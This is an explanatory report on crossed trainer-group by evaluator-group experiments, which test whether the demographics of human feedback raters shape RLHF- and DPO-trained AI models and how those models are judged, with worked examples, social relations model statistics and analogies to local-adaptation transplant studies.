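# Crossed trainer-group by evaluator-group designs for studying how raters shape AI models

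## Why it matters who judges a model trained on one group's feedback

A crossed trainer-group by evaluator-group design is an experiment on AI models that learn from human feedback. Researchers recruit two or more groups of people, train a separate model on each group's feedback, and have every group judge every model. Statisticians call this "crossed" because it includes every pairing of a training group with a judging group. Researchers use the design to find out whether the backgrounds of the people who give feedback change the resulting model, and for whom.

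### How feedback becomes a model

A large language model is first trained to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through several more stages of training, together called post-training. In one of these stages, they use people's opinions of the model's answers. Usually a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In some projects, raters give a score instead, for example from one to five.

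In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits DPO with making such experiments much cheaper to run, which matters when a study has to train one model per group.

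With either method the model learns from the raters' taste, and the raters can be few. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF on language models. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. The paper states that the method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", whose identity, beliefs and cultural background may have affected their judgements.

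Human ratings now play a smaller part in training than they once did. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several parts of post-training and notes that developers now also use preferences generated by other AI models, though outsiders do not know the proportions for the latest systems. He still lists rater demographics among the field's open questions, including how a lack of diversity among raters would show up in the model.

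Raters from different backgrounds judge AI answers differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers from the same pool. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

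Such differences may not survive training, though. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a separate model for each of several countries on preferences they generated from survey answers. The trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' value profiles. Even if two groups' models do differ, one may be better for everybody, or each may be better for people who resemble its raters. Only judges can settle this, and the answer depends on which judges evaluate which models.

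### The table of trainers and judges

Suppose a study has two groups, A and B, one model trained on each group's feedback, and a ten-point scale for judging answers. With invented numbers, the complete results might look like this:

| | Judged by group A | Judged by group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A's feedback | 8 | 5 |
| Trained on group B's feedback | 7 | 6 |

Each row of the table represents a trainer group, the people whose feedback went into a model. Each column represents an evaluator group, the people who judge the finished models. Each cell holds the average score that one evaluator group gives to one trainer group's models, since a careful study trains more than one model per group. The cells where the trainer and evaluator groups are the same, 8 and 6 here, form the diagonal. The design is fully crossed if every evaluator group judges the models of every trainer group.

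The main effect of the trainer group is the part of each score that reflects how good its models are across all evaluators. In the example, both rows average 6.5, so neither group's feedback produced a better model overall. The main effect of the evaluator group is the part that reflects how lenient the group is toward all models. Group A's column averages 7.5 and group B's 5.5, so group A's members score models two points higher on average.

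The diagonal scores are 8 and 6, but two equally good models and these two levels of leniency would alone produce 7.5 and 5.5. The extra half point in each score is in-group preference, meaning that evaluators score their own group's models higher than the two main effects predict. Analysts summarize this preference as a single number, the own-group term, by comparing the diagonal with the rest of the table.

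Evaluators can show an in-group preference without knowing who trained the model, so the term doesn't imply loyalty. If people in group A like short, blunt answers, their feedback will train A's model to give such answers, and other people in group A will tend to like the result.

A surplus on the diagonal doesn't require each group to rank its own model first. If both groups scored A's model two points higher, it would get 10 from A and 7 from B. B's members would then prefer A's model to their own, 7 to 6. But they would prefer it by one point while A's members would prefer it by three, so the surplus would still be half a point.

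### What a researcher loses by filling only part of the table

A complete table needs more judges and judgements than a partial one, and researchers have often filled in only part of it. The example shows what each shortcut would have led them to believe.

The most natural shortcut is to let each group judge only its own model, which fills the diagonal and nothing else. The study returns an 8 and a 6. At least three complete tables fit those two numbers:

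| | A's model is better | A's members are more lenient | Leniency and in-group preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model, judged by A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B's model, judged by B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A's model, judged by B | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B's model, judged by A | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If each group judges only the model trained on its own feedback, a researcher cannot separate the quality of the models, the leniency of the judges and the preference for one's own group's model. Distinguishing these explanations requires the two missing cells, in which each group judges the other group's model. Ali and colleagues measured a gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings of the same pool of answers, so differences in leniency would have produced a gap between the two groups of judges even if the models had been identical.

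Comparing a trained model with a baseline controls for how lenient evaluators are, because the same person judges both answers. It doesn't show whether an improvement is general or specific to one country. Agarwal and colleagues had evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compare answers from the model trained for their own country with answers from a baseline model, without knowing which was which. Most Indian evaluators found the Indian model more typical of Indian values than the baseline, but they might have said the same of the Brazilian model, which they weren't shown.

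*Population Fidelity* (2026) gives a reason to evaluate a tuned model against more than its target group, although it compares models' answers with survey data and uses no human judges. The study fine-tuned models towards particular countries, including Germany and Mexico. In one test, on happiness, the changes for the target country were not consistently more favourable than those for the other countries in the survey. Finding this required looking at the other countries as well as the target.

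Another shortcut is to have one group judge all the models, which fills one column. Differences in leniency again don't affect the comparison, since the same people score everything. If group A judges, its own model wins, 8 to 7, and the researcher may conclude that A's feedback makes better models. If group B had judged instead, A's model would have lost, 6 to 5, and the conclusion would have been the opposite. The researcher can't tell from one column whether a model is better for everyone or happens to suit these judges.

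Averaging scores from a mixed crowd does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on the crowd's composition. If four fifths of the judges come from group A, A's model averages 7.4 and B's model 6.8. With equal numbers from each group, both models average 6.5, and the researcher would miss that the groups disagree. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording who gave each score and keeping the two groups' scores separate.

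A researcher who has only one model to study, such as an outsider auditing a commercial chatbot, can still ask several groups to judge it and so fill one row. In the example, A's model gets 8 from group A and 5 from group B. Only part of this three-point gap reflects how well the model suits B, because B's members are stricter in general. They also give their own group's model one point less than A's members give it. Across the two models they rate two points lower on average, so two points of the gap are strictness and the remaining point has to do with how well A's model suits them. One row can't separate the judges' leniency from the fit between judges and model, but it does show whether different groups are equally satisfied with a product, which is enough for some purposes.

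In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly with the contractors who had trained it, but also with contractors who had produced none of the training data. The new contractors preferred it to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones, so the original raters were not simply recognising their own taste. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted to see results from broader groups of users. Because they had only one trainer group, they could not tell whether other raters would have produced a model that the new contractors liked more.

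### Why software cannot take the judges' place

The cheapest judge is another AI model. Ali and colleagues, for example, trained models on the feedback of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the results. They checked these scores against human experts and found 85% agreement. This is a useful measure of how well GPT-4o-mini matches experts, but it gives little evidence of how well it matches conservative or Black participants.

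In the table, a software judge is a single column that belongs to no recruited group, and it would be harmless only if its ratings were equally distant from every group's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were, and the researchers compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real groups of annotators. When not told whom to imitate, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, they matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.089 before instruction tuning (the training that makes a model follow requests) and 0.047 after it. They matched men and women about equally well.

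The gap after instruction tuning is modest, and larger commercial judges may behave differently. Still, this kind of bias distorts a crossed design in a way that it would not distort an ordinary benchmark. If the automated judge's preferences are closer to group A's, the model trained on group A's feedback scores higher, and the researcher mistakes the judge's similarity to group A for general quality in the model.

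Telling a model to answer as a member of each group has not reliably simulated the missing columns. Occhipinti and colleagues found that it made matters worse for minority groups, because the instruction moved the model's ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how people from different backgrounds rate the safety of AI-generated images, found that prompting a rater based on Google's Gemma model to represent a specific group, such as Asian women of Generation X, brought small and inconsistent gains in agreement with that group.

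In data from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive one comment was on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups averaged 0.375, although the women disagreed among themselves far more. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave ratings that averaged about 0.36 when told to answer as a man, but about 0.05, near the harmless end of the scale, when told to answer as a woman. Eight people and one comment are weak evidence, but a researcher who had used these simulated judges would have recorded a large difference in leniency between two groups whose real averages were identical.

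## How to build a study in which every group judges every group's models

Most of the work in building a complete table is making sure the rows differ only in whose feedback was used to train the model, and the columns only in who is judging.

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of this design, from before today's chatbots. The researchers trained simple text classifiers to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Some classifiers learned from men's ratings, some from women's and some from a mixture, and the researchers tested each one against further ratings by men, by women and by both. A study of language models has more stages, because people have to read what the models write, but it follows the same basic design.

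### Recruiting trainers and evaluators

The researcher first picks a trait that might shape people's taste in answers and a rule for sorting each recruit into one group. The choice of groups often depends on how many people of each kind can be recruited. Binns and colleagues chose gender largely because it gave them large samples of equal size, but warned that it would rarely be the division a platform cares about most. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 online workers whether a moderator should treat two similar comments alike. They got only 12 responses from non-binary people, so they left that group out of their analyses of gender, and they reduced race and age to two categories each.

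Researchers should recruit every group through the same platforms. Lerner and colleagues recruited half their workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and half on Prolific, and pooled them after finding that the two halves had similar demographics and similar levels of internal disagreement. If one group had come mainly from one platform, a difference between platforms would have looked like a difference between groups.

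Within each group, the researcher then randomly assigns each person to be either a trainer or an evaluator, never both. Suppose instead that the same people did both jobs. A researcher splits 40 people into groups A and B by coin toss, and by chance A has more people who like bullet points, so A's model learns to write them. When the same 40 people judge the models, A's members will tend to prefer A's model because it was trained to suit them. The table will show an in-group preference even though the groups were arbitrary. With new judges, also split by coin toss, this preference would on average disappear.

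Overlap of this kind makes a study of image generation hard to interpret. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with Montreal residents to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, to local ideas of a good public space. Eighteen participants compared pairs of images, and the researchers applied DPO to their choices. Participants then compared images from the adapted and original models. They favoured the adapted model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and gave some 1,100 neutral answers.

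Most participants leaned towards the adapted model, but two who had joined late showed no preference. They had missed the workshops where the others agreed on what to look for. Two people are very little evidence, and they may have understood the criteria differently. But we would also expect this pattern if the model had learned the tastes of the people who built it, and we can't tell from the study whether other Montrealers would like the new images better. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this problem by including extra contractors who had supplied no training data.

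### Giving every trainer group the same material

All trainer groups should see the same prompts with the same candidate answers. If each group writes its own prompts, group A's feedback may be mostly about recipes and group B's about taxes, and the two models will differ for reasons that have little to do with the groups' preferences.

All groups need to rate the same answers, so the study can't use a common form of RLHF in which raters return to judge new answers as the model improves. After one round, the groups' models have diverged, so each group would rate different answers in the second round. A single round on a fixed pool of answers avoids this problem but is further from how companies train their products.

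Each group should also supply the same number of judgements, from the same number of people. In an earlier data set that Lerner and colleagues built on, workers could label as many comments as they liked, so a few people might have supplied most of the labels. For their own data, they gave each worker 20 pairs of comments, spread evenly over four categories, and had at least ten workers label each pair. But when they trained classifiers, they combined the two data sets and used whatever each group had supplied. Their published subgroup sizes total about 440 annotators under 38 and 2,160 aged 38 or over. Any difference between those two groups' classifiers could therefore come from the amount of data as well as from the annotators' opinions.

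Binns and colleagues used resampling to balance the number of ratings from men and women. For each comment rated by both, they drew ten men's ratings for a male training set and ten women's ratings for a female one, then averaged each group of ten. They drew with replacement, so the same rating could appear several times. The female set still contained less information, because ten workers had rated each comment and only 28.6% of the workforce were women. On a typical comment, the ten ratings drawn for the female set came from about three women.

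Ties can also leave the groups with training sets of different sizes. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so a group that is undecided more often will supply less usable data from the same number of comparisons. Mushkani and colleagues, for example, did not use neutral ratings in training. The researcher can trim the larger data set to match the smaller one.

The researcher shouldn't correct for differences in how much raters within each group disagree. Binns and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.468 among women and 0.494 among men. A group that disagrees more gives a noisier training signal and may get a worse model. That is a consequence of learning from that group, so it belongs in the main effect of the trainer group.

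### Training several runs per group

Suppose a study has 120 trainers in each group. If researchers pool them, they get one model per group and can't tell whether a difference between the models comes from the groups, the particular people or random variation in training. If they instead split each group into four panels of 30, they get four training runs per group with no raters in common. The spread among the four shows how much a model changes when different people from the same group train it. The drawback is that each run learns from only a quarter of the data. The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect.

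Neither classifier study used new raters for each run. Binns and colleagues built ten training sets per group, each time sampling again from the people who had rated each comment. This captures some of the variation between raters, but only within the original pool. Lerner and colleagues trained 20 versions of each group's classifier, each with a different division of the same labels between training, tuning and testing. The spread across these versions reflects how the labels were divided and gives little indication of how the results would differ with other raters.

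Every run starts from the same base model and uses the same settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Researchers ideally choose these settings once, using separate pilot feedback. If they tune the settings separately for each group, differences between the models may reflect how well each was tuned rather than which group trained it.

### Adding reference rows

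Two more rows make the table easier to interpret. One is for a model trained on feedback from all groups mixed together. The other is for the base model itself, meaning the model from which every run started, with no further training. In the invented example from the previous section, they might look like this:

| | Judged by group A | Judged by group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A's feedback | 8 | 5 |
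| Trained on group B's feedback | 7 | 6 |
| Trained on mixed feedback | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Base model | 6 | 4 |

The base model's row shows how much training improved the ratings. Each group rates the model trained on its own feedback two points above the base model, and the model trained on the other group's feedback one point above it, so each group benefits even from the other's feedback. Without this row, a reader could see that B's members give A's model a 5 and conclude that A's feedback had made the model worse for them.

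The mixed row shows how much each group loses by sharing a model, which here is half a point. If the mixed model had scored 8.5 and 6.5 instead, neither group would have had a reason to want its own model, even with the same in-group preference in the first two rows. Binns and colleagues found something similar. Their mixed classifiers caught a larger share of the toxic comments than the male or female classifiers did, whether the test ratings came from men, women or both.

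The mixed model should get the same amount of feedback as each group's model. Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings per comment for the mixed sets, as they did for the single-group sets. Lerner and colleagues trained their control classifier on everybody's labels, so its results combine the effects of mixing and extra data.

A reference row has no group of its own and therefore no diagonal cell. It stays out of the calculation of the own-group term.

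### Generating answers and collecting judgements

All the models then answer the same prompts, none of which appeared in the training data, with the same generation settings. Mushkani and colleagues used such held-out prompts, and for their side-by-side illustrations they also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the randomness in generating an image.

The choice of prompts affects how large a preference researchers can find. In the Montreal study, raters gave fewer neutral answers to images made from human-written prompts than to images made from prompts written by GPT-4o, possibly because the human prompts were more specific. Lerner and colleagues collected new labels on 1,500 pairs of comments chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them most. Contentious items are useful for finding out whether groups differ at all, but the results will overstate how much the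 difference matters in ordinary use. Researchers can include both contentious and ordinary prompts and report the results separately.

Selecting among the answers has a similar effect. For the training comparisons, Mushkani and colleagues generated up to 20 images per prompt and kept the four that looked least alike. That makes sense for training, because people can more easily choose between images that differ. At the judging stage, it would exaggerate the differences between models, so the researcher should use each model's first output.

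Evaluators see the answers in random order, without being told which model wrote them. In side-by-side comparisons, researchers also randomize which answer appears on the left. Blinding keeps evaluators from favoring their own group's model out of loyalty, unless they can tell from the answers which group trained it. For example, an evaluator might notice that a model trained on British raters' feedback writes "colour". Researchers can ask evaluators at the end to guess whose feedback trained each model, and check whether the guesses beat chance.

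Each evaluator should judge models from every trainer group. Otherwise, the stricter members of group B might happen to judge group A's model while the more lenient members judge group B's, and the difference in strictness would look like a difference between the models.

Judging every group's models takes a long time, and people judge less carefully when they are tired. In pilot trials, the Montreal participants struggled to rate each pair of images on six criteria, so the researchers showed them three of the criteria at random. The same approach works for prompts. Each evaluator sees a random subset of the prompts, with answers from every trainer group for each one.

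### Three ways to fill a cell

The simplest way to fill a cell is to have evaluators rate each answer on a scale and take the average. Ratings show how satisfied people are as well as which model they prefer, and they preserve both main effects. But people use scales differently, and not only in how lenient they are. Suppose everybody thinks A's model is better to the same degree, but A's members use the full scale and B's members stay close to the middle. A's members might give A's model an 8 and B's model a 6, while B's members give them a 6 and a 5. The diagonal cells then average 6.5 and the other two average 6, so the table shows half a point of in-group preference that comes only from how the groups use the scale.

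Head-to-head choices avoid much of this. An evaluator reads one answer from A's model and one from B's to the same prompt and picks the better one. A lenient judge and a strict judge both have to pick exactly one, so leniency drops out, and in-group preference appears as a difference between the groups' choice rates:

| | Group A's members choose A's model | Group B's members choose A's model | Difference |
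|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| A's model better overall | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

In the second row, both groups prefer A's model, but A's members prefer it more often, and the difference between the groups is the same as in the first row. The average of the two rates, 50% in the first row and 65% in the second, shows which model is better overall. Head-to-head choices can't show whether either model is good, since both could be bad. They also take more work as groups are added, because the number of pairs of models to compare rises from one with two groups to 15 with six.

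Researchers also have to decide how to handle ties, which can change the result considerably. The counts in the Montreal study add up to 2,100, the same total that *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) gives for the evaluation workshop. Without the neutral answers, the adapted model won 70% of the comparisons. If each neutral answer counts as half a win for each side, it won about 60%. In a crossed study, this matters most when one group calls more ties than another, because a difference in decisiveness can then look like a difference in taste. Forcing a choice removes the ties, but undecided people will then guess, which pulls every group's rate towards 50%.

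The classifier studies filled their cells in a third way, without anyone judging a finished model. Members of the evaluator group label some items, and the researcher keeps these labels out of training and records in each cell how well the model predicts them. This method is cheap, it can use existing data, and no judge can be swayed by knowing who trained the model. It suits both classifiers and reward models. For example, a researcher can train a reward model on group A's choices and count how often it predicts group B's.

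But the column's main effect now reflects how predictable a group's labels are, which depends only partly on the group's leniency. In Binns and colleagues' study, both the male and the female classifiers caught 46% to 47% of the comments that men considered toxic, but only 42% to 43% of those that women did. Predictions also depend on the exact question people answered. Lerner and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on what annotators thought the average American would say, because they had too few labels on people's own opinions.

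Each classifier produces a probability, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. Lerner and colleagues set this threshold separately for each evaluator group, using some of that group's own labels. This stops a classifier from scoring lower only because its trainers said yes more often than its evaluators do. But if the groups really do differ in how often they say yes, the adjustment removes part of the difference the study is meant to measure.

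For a language model that people will talk to, I would not treat prediction as a substitute for judgement.

### Round robins, among groups and among individuals

When the same groups supply both the trainers and the evaluators, the design is a round robin. Three groups give a table of nine cells, and six groups give 36. Within each group, the trainers and evaluators are still different people.

A round robin can also work with individuals. Each person gives feedback, the researcher trains a small model on that person's feedback alone, and everyone judges every model. With 20 people and ten answers from each model, each participant reads 200 answers. Getting enough training data from each person is harder. The 18 participants in the Montreal study made 42,235 comparisons, an average of more than 2,300 each, so motivated people can supply a lot. But the researchers pooled the comparisons and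 never tested whether one person's share would be enough to train a model.

The individual version can show how much of the preference has to do with groups, which the group version can't. Everyone is both trainer and judge, the overlap described earlier, but here the researcher can measure its effect and separate it from the group effect. Suppose there are ten people from each group. After adjusting for judges' leniency and models' general quality, people score their own model 1 point higher than expected, the models of others in their group 0.1 higher, and the other group's models about 0.2 lower. Most of the preference is then personal, and only the 0.3-point gap between the last two figures has to do with the group. A study that pooled each group's feedback and let the trainers judge would have mixed the personal and group preferences together.

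### The social relations model

Psychologists have analysed tables like this for decades, with people in place of AI models. Kenny (2021) traces their main tool, the social relations model, to his work with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, which the two published in 1984. Warner, Kenny and Stoto had set out the statistics for round-robin data in 1979. The model divides each score that one person gives another into parts:

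score = overall average + judge effect + target effect + relationship effect + error

Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, call these parts leniency, popularity and unique liking when the score measures how much people like each other. The names carry over easily:

| Part | When people rate each other | When people rate each other's models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge effect | How much this person likes others in general | How generously this person scores all the models |
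| Target effect | How much others like this person in general | How well the model trained on this person's feedback does with all judges |
| Relationship effect | How much this judge likes this person beyond what the other two effects predict | How much this judge likes this person's model beyond what the other two effects predict |

The judge and target effects correspond to the two main effects in the group table. In-group preference means that relationship effects are higher on average when the judge and the trainer come from the same group. Relationship effects can be large without in-group preference if people have strong tastes unrelated to group membership.

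The relationship effect is simpler with AI models than with people. When every judge reads the same fixed set of answers, the effect can only come from how a judge's taste fits those answers. At a party, Debby may be charming to Alan and cold to Bernd, so what each man thinks of her depends partly on how she treated him.

People in these studies usually don't rate themselves, so the diagonal is empty. *Round robin analysis of variance* (Warner, 1980) described a modified analysis that allows for the empty cells. An example from Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* shows why simple averages aren't enough. Six people rate each other, and the overall average is 4.1. Person A gives an average of 5.4, which looks like 1.3 points of leniency, but the estimated judge effect is only 1.208. The others give A low ratings, and A doesn't rate A, so the five people A rates are slightly more popular than the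 six as a whole, which accounts for part of A's high average.

A person can judge the AI model trained on their own feedback, so the diagonal does not have to be empty. If everyone does this, ordinary row and column averages give the main effects. A researcher who wants to keep personal fit out of the group comparison can drop the diagonal cells and use the modified formulas.

The social relations model treats judges and targets as random effects, meaning a sample from a larger population. It aims to estimate how much people in general vary, more than to score any one participant. With a small sample, the raw estimates exaggerate this variation. In Kenny's example, the six judge effects have a variance of 1.772, but each is based on only five ratings and so includes some of that judge's particular likes and dislikes. Correcting for this lowers the variance to 1.306. Kenny requires at least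 four people in every round robin to make this correction.

Separating the relationship effect from error requires repeated measurement. If Ana gives Ben's model an unexpectedly high score once, she may like its style or may have been in a good mood. Back and Kenny ask for at least two observations of each pair, which Ana can easily provide by judging Ben's model on many prompts. But all those answers come from one training run, so a quirk of that run will look like a stable feature of Ben's taste. To rule this out, the researcher would have to train a second model on a different batch of Ben's feedback.

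Because everyone both trains and judges, a round robin can also show whether liking is mutual. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, uses the term dyadic reciprocity for a correlation between two people's relationship effects. If the preferences come from shared taste, then when Ana especially likes Ben's model, Ben should usually especially like hers. Locke also describes generalized reciprocity, a correlation between a person's judge effect and target effect. Here, a positive correlation would mean that generous judges also tend to train popular models.

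### The block design for two groups

Back and Kenny describe a second layout, the block design, which splits people into two subgroups and has each person rate everyone in the other one. At a speed-dating event, for example, men and women rate each other. In a study of groups A and B, each group would judge only the other's models. That would leave the diagonal of the group table empty, so the study could not detect an in-group preference.

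The block design becomes useful if the two subgroups are trainers and evaluators, with members of A and B in each. Every evaluator judges every trainer's model, and the trainers judge nothing. Nobody meets their own model, so the table is a full rectangle with no cells to skip. For two trainers and two evaluators from each group, it looks like this:

| | Evaluators A3 and A4 | Evaluators B3 and B4 |
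|---|---|---|
| Models of trainers A1 and A2 | Same group | Different group |
| Models of trainers B1 and B2 | Different group | Same group |

Averaging the scores within each of the four blocks gives the four cells of the group table. This design has the advantage of cleanly separating the people whose taste shaped the models from the people who judge them, but the researcher can no longer measure reciprocity because no one does both.

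*The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data* (Kluger, Ackerman and colleagues) shows how to analyse block designs that pair people from two different categories, such as mothers and children. The methods handle both continuous ratings and yes-or-no verdicts such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". A study with too little feedback per person can replace each trainer with a panel of 30 and train one model on the panel's combined feedback. The training runs then become the targets, and the rest of the layout stays the same.

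## Separating model quality, judge leniency and in-group preference

Once every cell of the group table has a score, a researcher can work out the in-group preference with a few subtractions. Here is another invented example, this time with scores on a seven-point scale:

| | Judged by group A | Judged by group B | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A's feedback | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
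| Trained on group B's feedback | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Column average | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

A's model leads by one point on the diagonal, 5.6 to 4.6, but by only 0.2 in the row averages. The other 0.8 is the difference in leniency between the two evaluator groups.

### Taking a cell apart

Each score in the table is a sum, much as in the social relations model:

score = baseline + trainer-group effect + evaluator-group effect + own-group term (diagonal cells only) + remainder

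The two main effects, model quality and judge leniency, are measured here as differences from the average model and the average judge, so each set of effects averages zero. The remainder includes everything else, such as noise and any extra preference an evaluator group has for a particular trainer group's model.

Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, use this equation for plants and animals moved between habitats. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, uses it for AI models that judge one another's writing. For the invented table it gives:

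| Cell | Baseline | Trainer-group effect | Evaluator-group effect | Own-group term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model, judged by A | 4.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 5.6 |
| A's model, judged by B | 4.7 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| B's model, judged by A | 4.7 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B's model, judged by B | 4.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 4.6 |

The baseline is 4.7, but the grand mean of the four cells is 4.9 because half of them include an extra 0.4 of in-group preference. An analyst can also start from the grand mean, and the same preference then appears as +0.2 in the diagonal cells and −0.2 in the other two. The ten-point example at the start of the report also started from the grand mean, so its half-point surplus on the diagonal corresponds to an own-group term of one point.

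With two groups, the equation has four quantities to estimate: the baseline, the difference between the models, the difference in leniency and the own-group term. There are also only four cells, so the equation can reproduce any four numbers exactly. The remainder of zero in every cell therefore doesn't show that the equation describes the groups well.

### Why both main effects cancel

The quickest way to get the own-group term is to average the diagonal cells and subtract the average of the others. Here the diagonal cells average 5.1 and the other two average 4.7, so the term is 0.4.

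This works for any complete square table. Suppose there are k groups. The diagonal has k cells, one from each row and one from each column, so its average includes every trainer-group effect once and every evaluator-group effect once. Both sets average zero and drop out. The other k(k − 1) cells include each row k − 1 times and each column k − 1 times, so the effects drop out of their average as well:

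average of the diagonal = baseline + own-group term

average of the other cells = baseline

difference = own-group term

With real data, each cell also has a remainder. Analysts usually fit the equation by least squares, choosing the values that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. The fitted remainders then average zero both on and off the diagonal, so the subtraction gives exactly the fitted term. Żatuchin also states this equality.

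The cancellation depends on giving every cell the same weight. Suppose a study collects 300 judgements of A's model from A's members and 100 judgements in each other cell. Averaging the individual judgements gives 5.35 for the diagonal, because A's high score counts three times as much as B's. The difference from the other cells is 0.65, of which 0.25 comes from leniency and model quality. *Some Things You Learn Aren't So* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1995), a paper on how psychologists misread such tables, advises weighting the cells equally when their unequal sizes are an accident of sampling.

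Gaps in the table cause a similar problem. In an example with three groups and no in-group preference, A's members give every model a 5, and the members of B and C give every model a 4. In the complete table, the diagonal and the other cells both average 4.33. If A's members never judge C's model, the other cells average only 4.2, and the subtraction gives a false preference of 0.13. Fitting the whole equation by regression avoids this error because it estimates A's leniency from the cells that A's members filled.

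With two groups, researchers often report the interaction contrast instead. A's members rate A's model 0.6 higher than B's (5.6 against 5.0), while B's members rate it 0.2 lower (4.4 against 4.6). The contrast is the difference between these two gaps, 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. This is twice the own-group term because the contrast subtracts the sum of the two off-diagonal cells from the sum of the two diagonal cells, while the own-group term uses the average of each pair.

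### Same-judge and same-model comparisons

A researcher could also look for in-group preference one group at a time. In a same-judge comparison, the members of one group score their own group's model and another group's model. In a same-model comparison, one model gets scores from its own trainer group and from another group. The invented table contains two of each:

| Comparison | Scores | Difference | How it arises |
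|---|---|---|---|
| A's members, own model against B's | 5.6 − 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.2 for quality |
| B's members, own model against A's | 4.6 − 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 for quality |
| A's model, own group against B's members | 5.6 − 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 for leniency |
| B's model, own group against A's members | 4.6 − 5.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 − 0.8 for leniency |

Leniency cancels out in a same-judge comparison because the same group scores both models, but differences in model quality remain. A's model is 0.2 better in general, which increases the preference A's members show for it and reduces the preference B's members show for their own. In a same-model comparison, quality cancels out and leniency causes the distortion. B's model gets a lower score from its own group than from A's members only because B's members are stricter. The distortion raises one group's apparent preference as much as it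 lowers the other's, so each pair of comparisons averages 0.4.

With two groups, the researcher can estimate the average preference but can't divide it between them. The first two rows of the table therefore don't show that A's members are three times as partial to their own model as B's members are. The same four scores would arise if the models were equally good and A's members had a preference of 0.6 and B's members one of 0.2, or if A's model were slightly better and both groups had a preference of 0.4.

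An average can also hide a group that has no preference. Rosnow and Rosenthal invent a study in which male and female therapists treat male and female patients, and judges rate how well the therapy worked. Female patients average 2 with female therapists and 0 with male ones, while male patients do equally badly with both, averaging −1. Removing the row and column effects still leaves +0.5 for each same-sex pair and −0.5 for each opposite-sex pair. Rosnow and Rosenthal read these remainders, called the interaction, as evidence that therapy tends to go better when patient and therapist are of the same sex.

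Rosnow and Rosenthal had good reason to insist on removing the main effects first. When Zuckerman and colleagues gave 551 psychological researchers a set of data analysis problems, about a third got the question on interactions wrong. But *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized* warns that reading only the residuals can sometimes lead to nonsensical conclusions, and the male patients are an example. A study of raters should report the own-group term next to the full table, so that readers can see whether both groups prefer their own model or one group accounts for the whole effect.

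### How biologists dealt with the same problem

Evolutionary biologists have argued for years about which of these comparisons to trust. They want to know whether populations have adapted to the places where they live, so they move plants or animals between sites and measure how well each population survives, grows or reproduces at each one. The results form a table like the one for trainer and evaluator groups:

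| Transplant experiment | Study of raters |
|---|---|
| Population | Models trained on one group's feedback |
| Site | Evaluator group |
| A population's general vigour | A model's general quality |
| A site's general richness | A group's leniency |
| "Local versus foreign": one site, its own population against others | Same-judge comparison |
| "Home versus away": one population, its own site against others | Same-model comparison |
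| All home cells against all other cells | Own-group term |

*Conceptual issues in local adaptation* (Kawecki and Ebert, 2004) recommended the local-versus-foreign comparison as the diagnostic test for local adaptation. Natural selection favours whichever genotype does best at a given site, so the test should measure how a population does relative to its competitors there. A plant perfectly adapted to poor soil may still grow better on rich soil, where other plants would crowd it out. The home-versus-away comparison would then wrongly suggest that the plant is not adapted to poor soil, because of the difference in soil quality alone.

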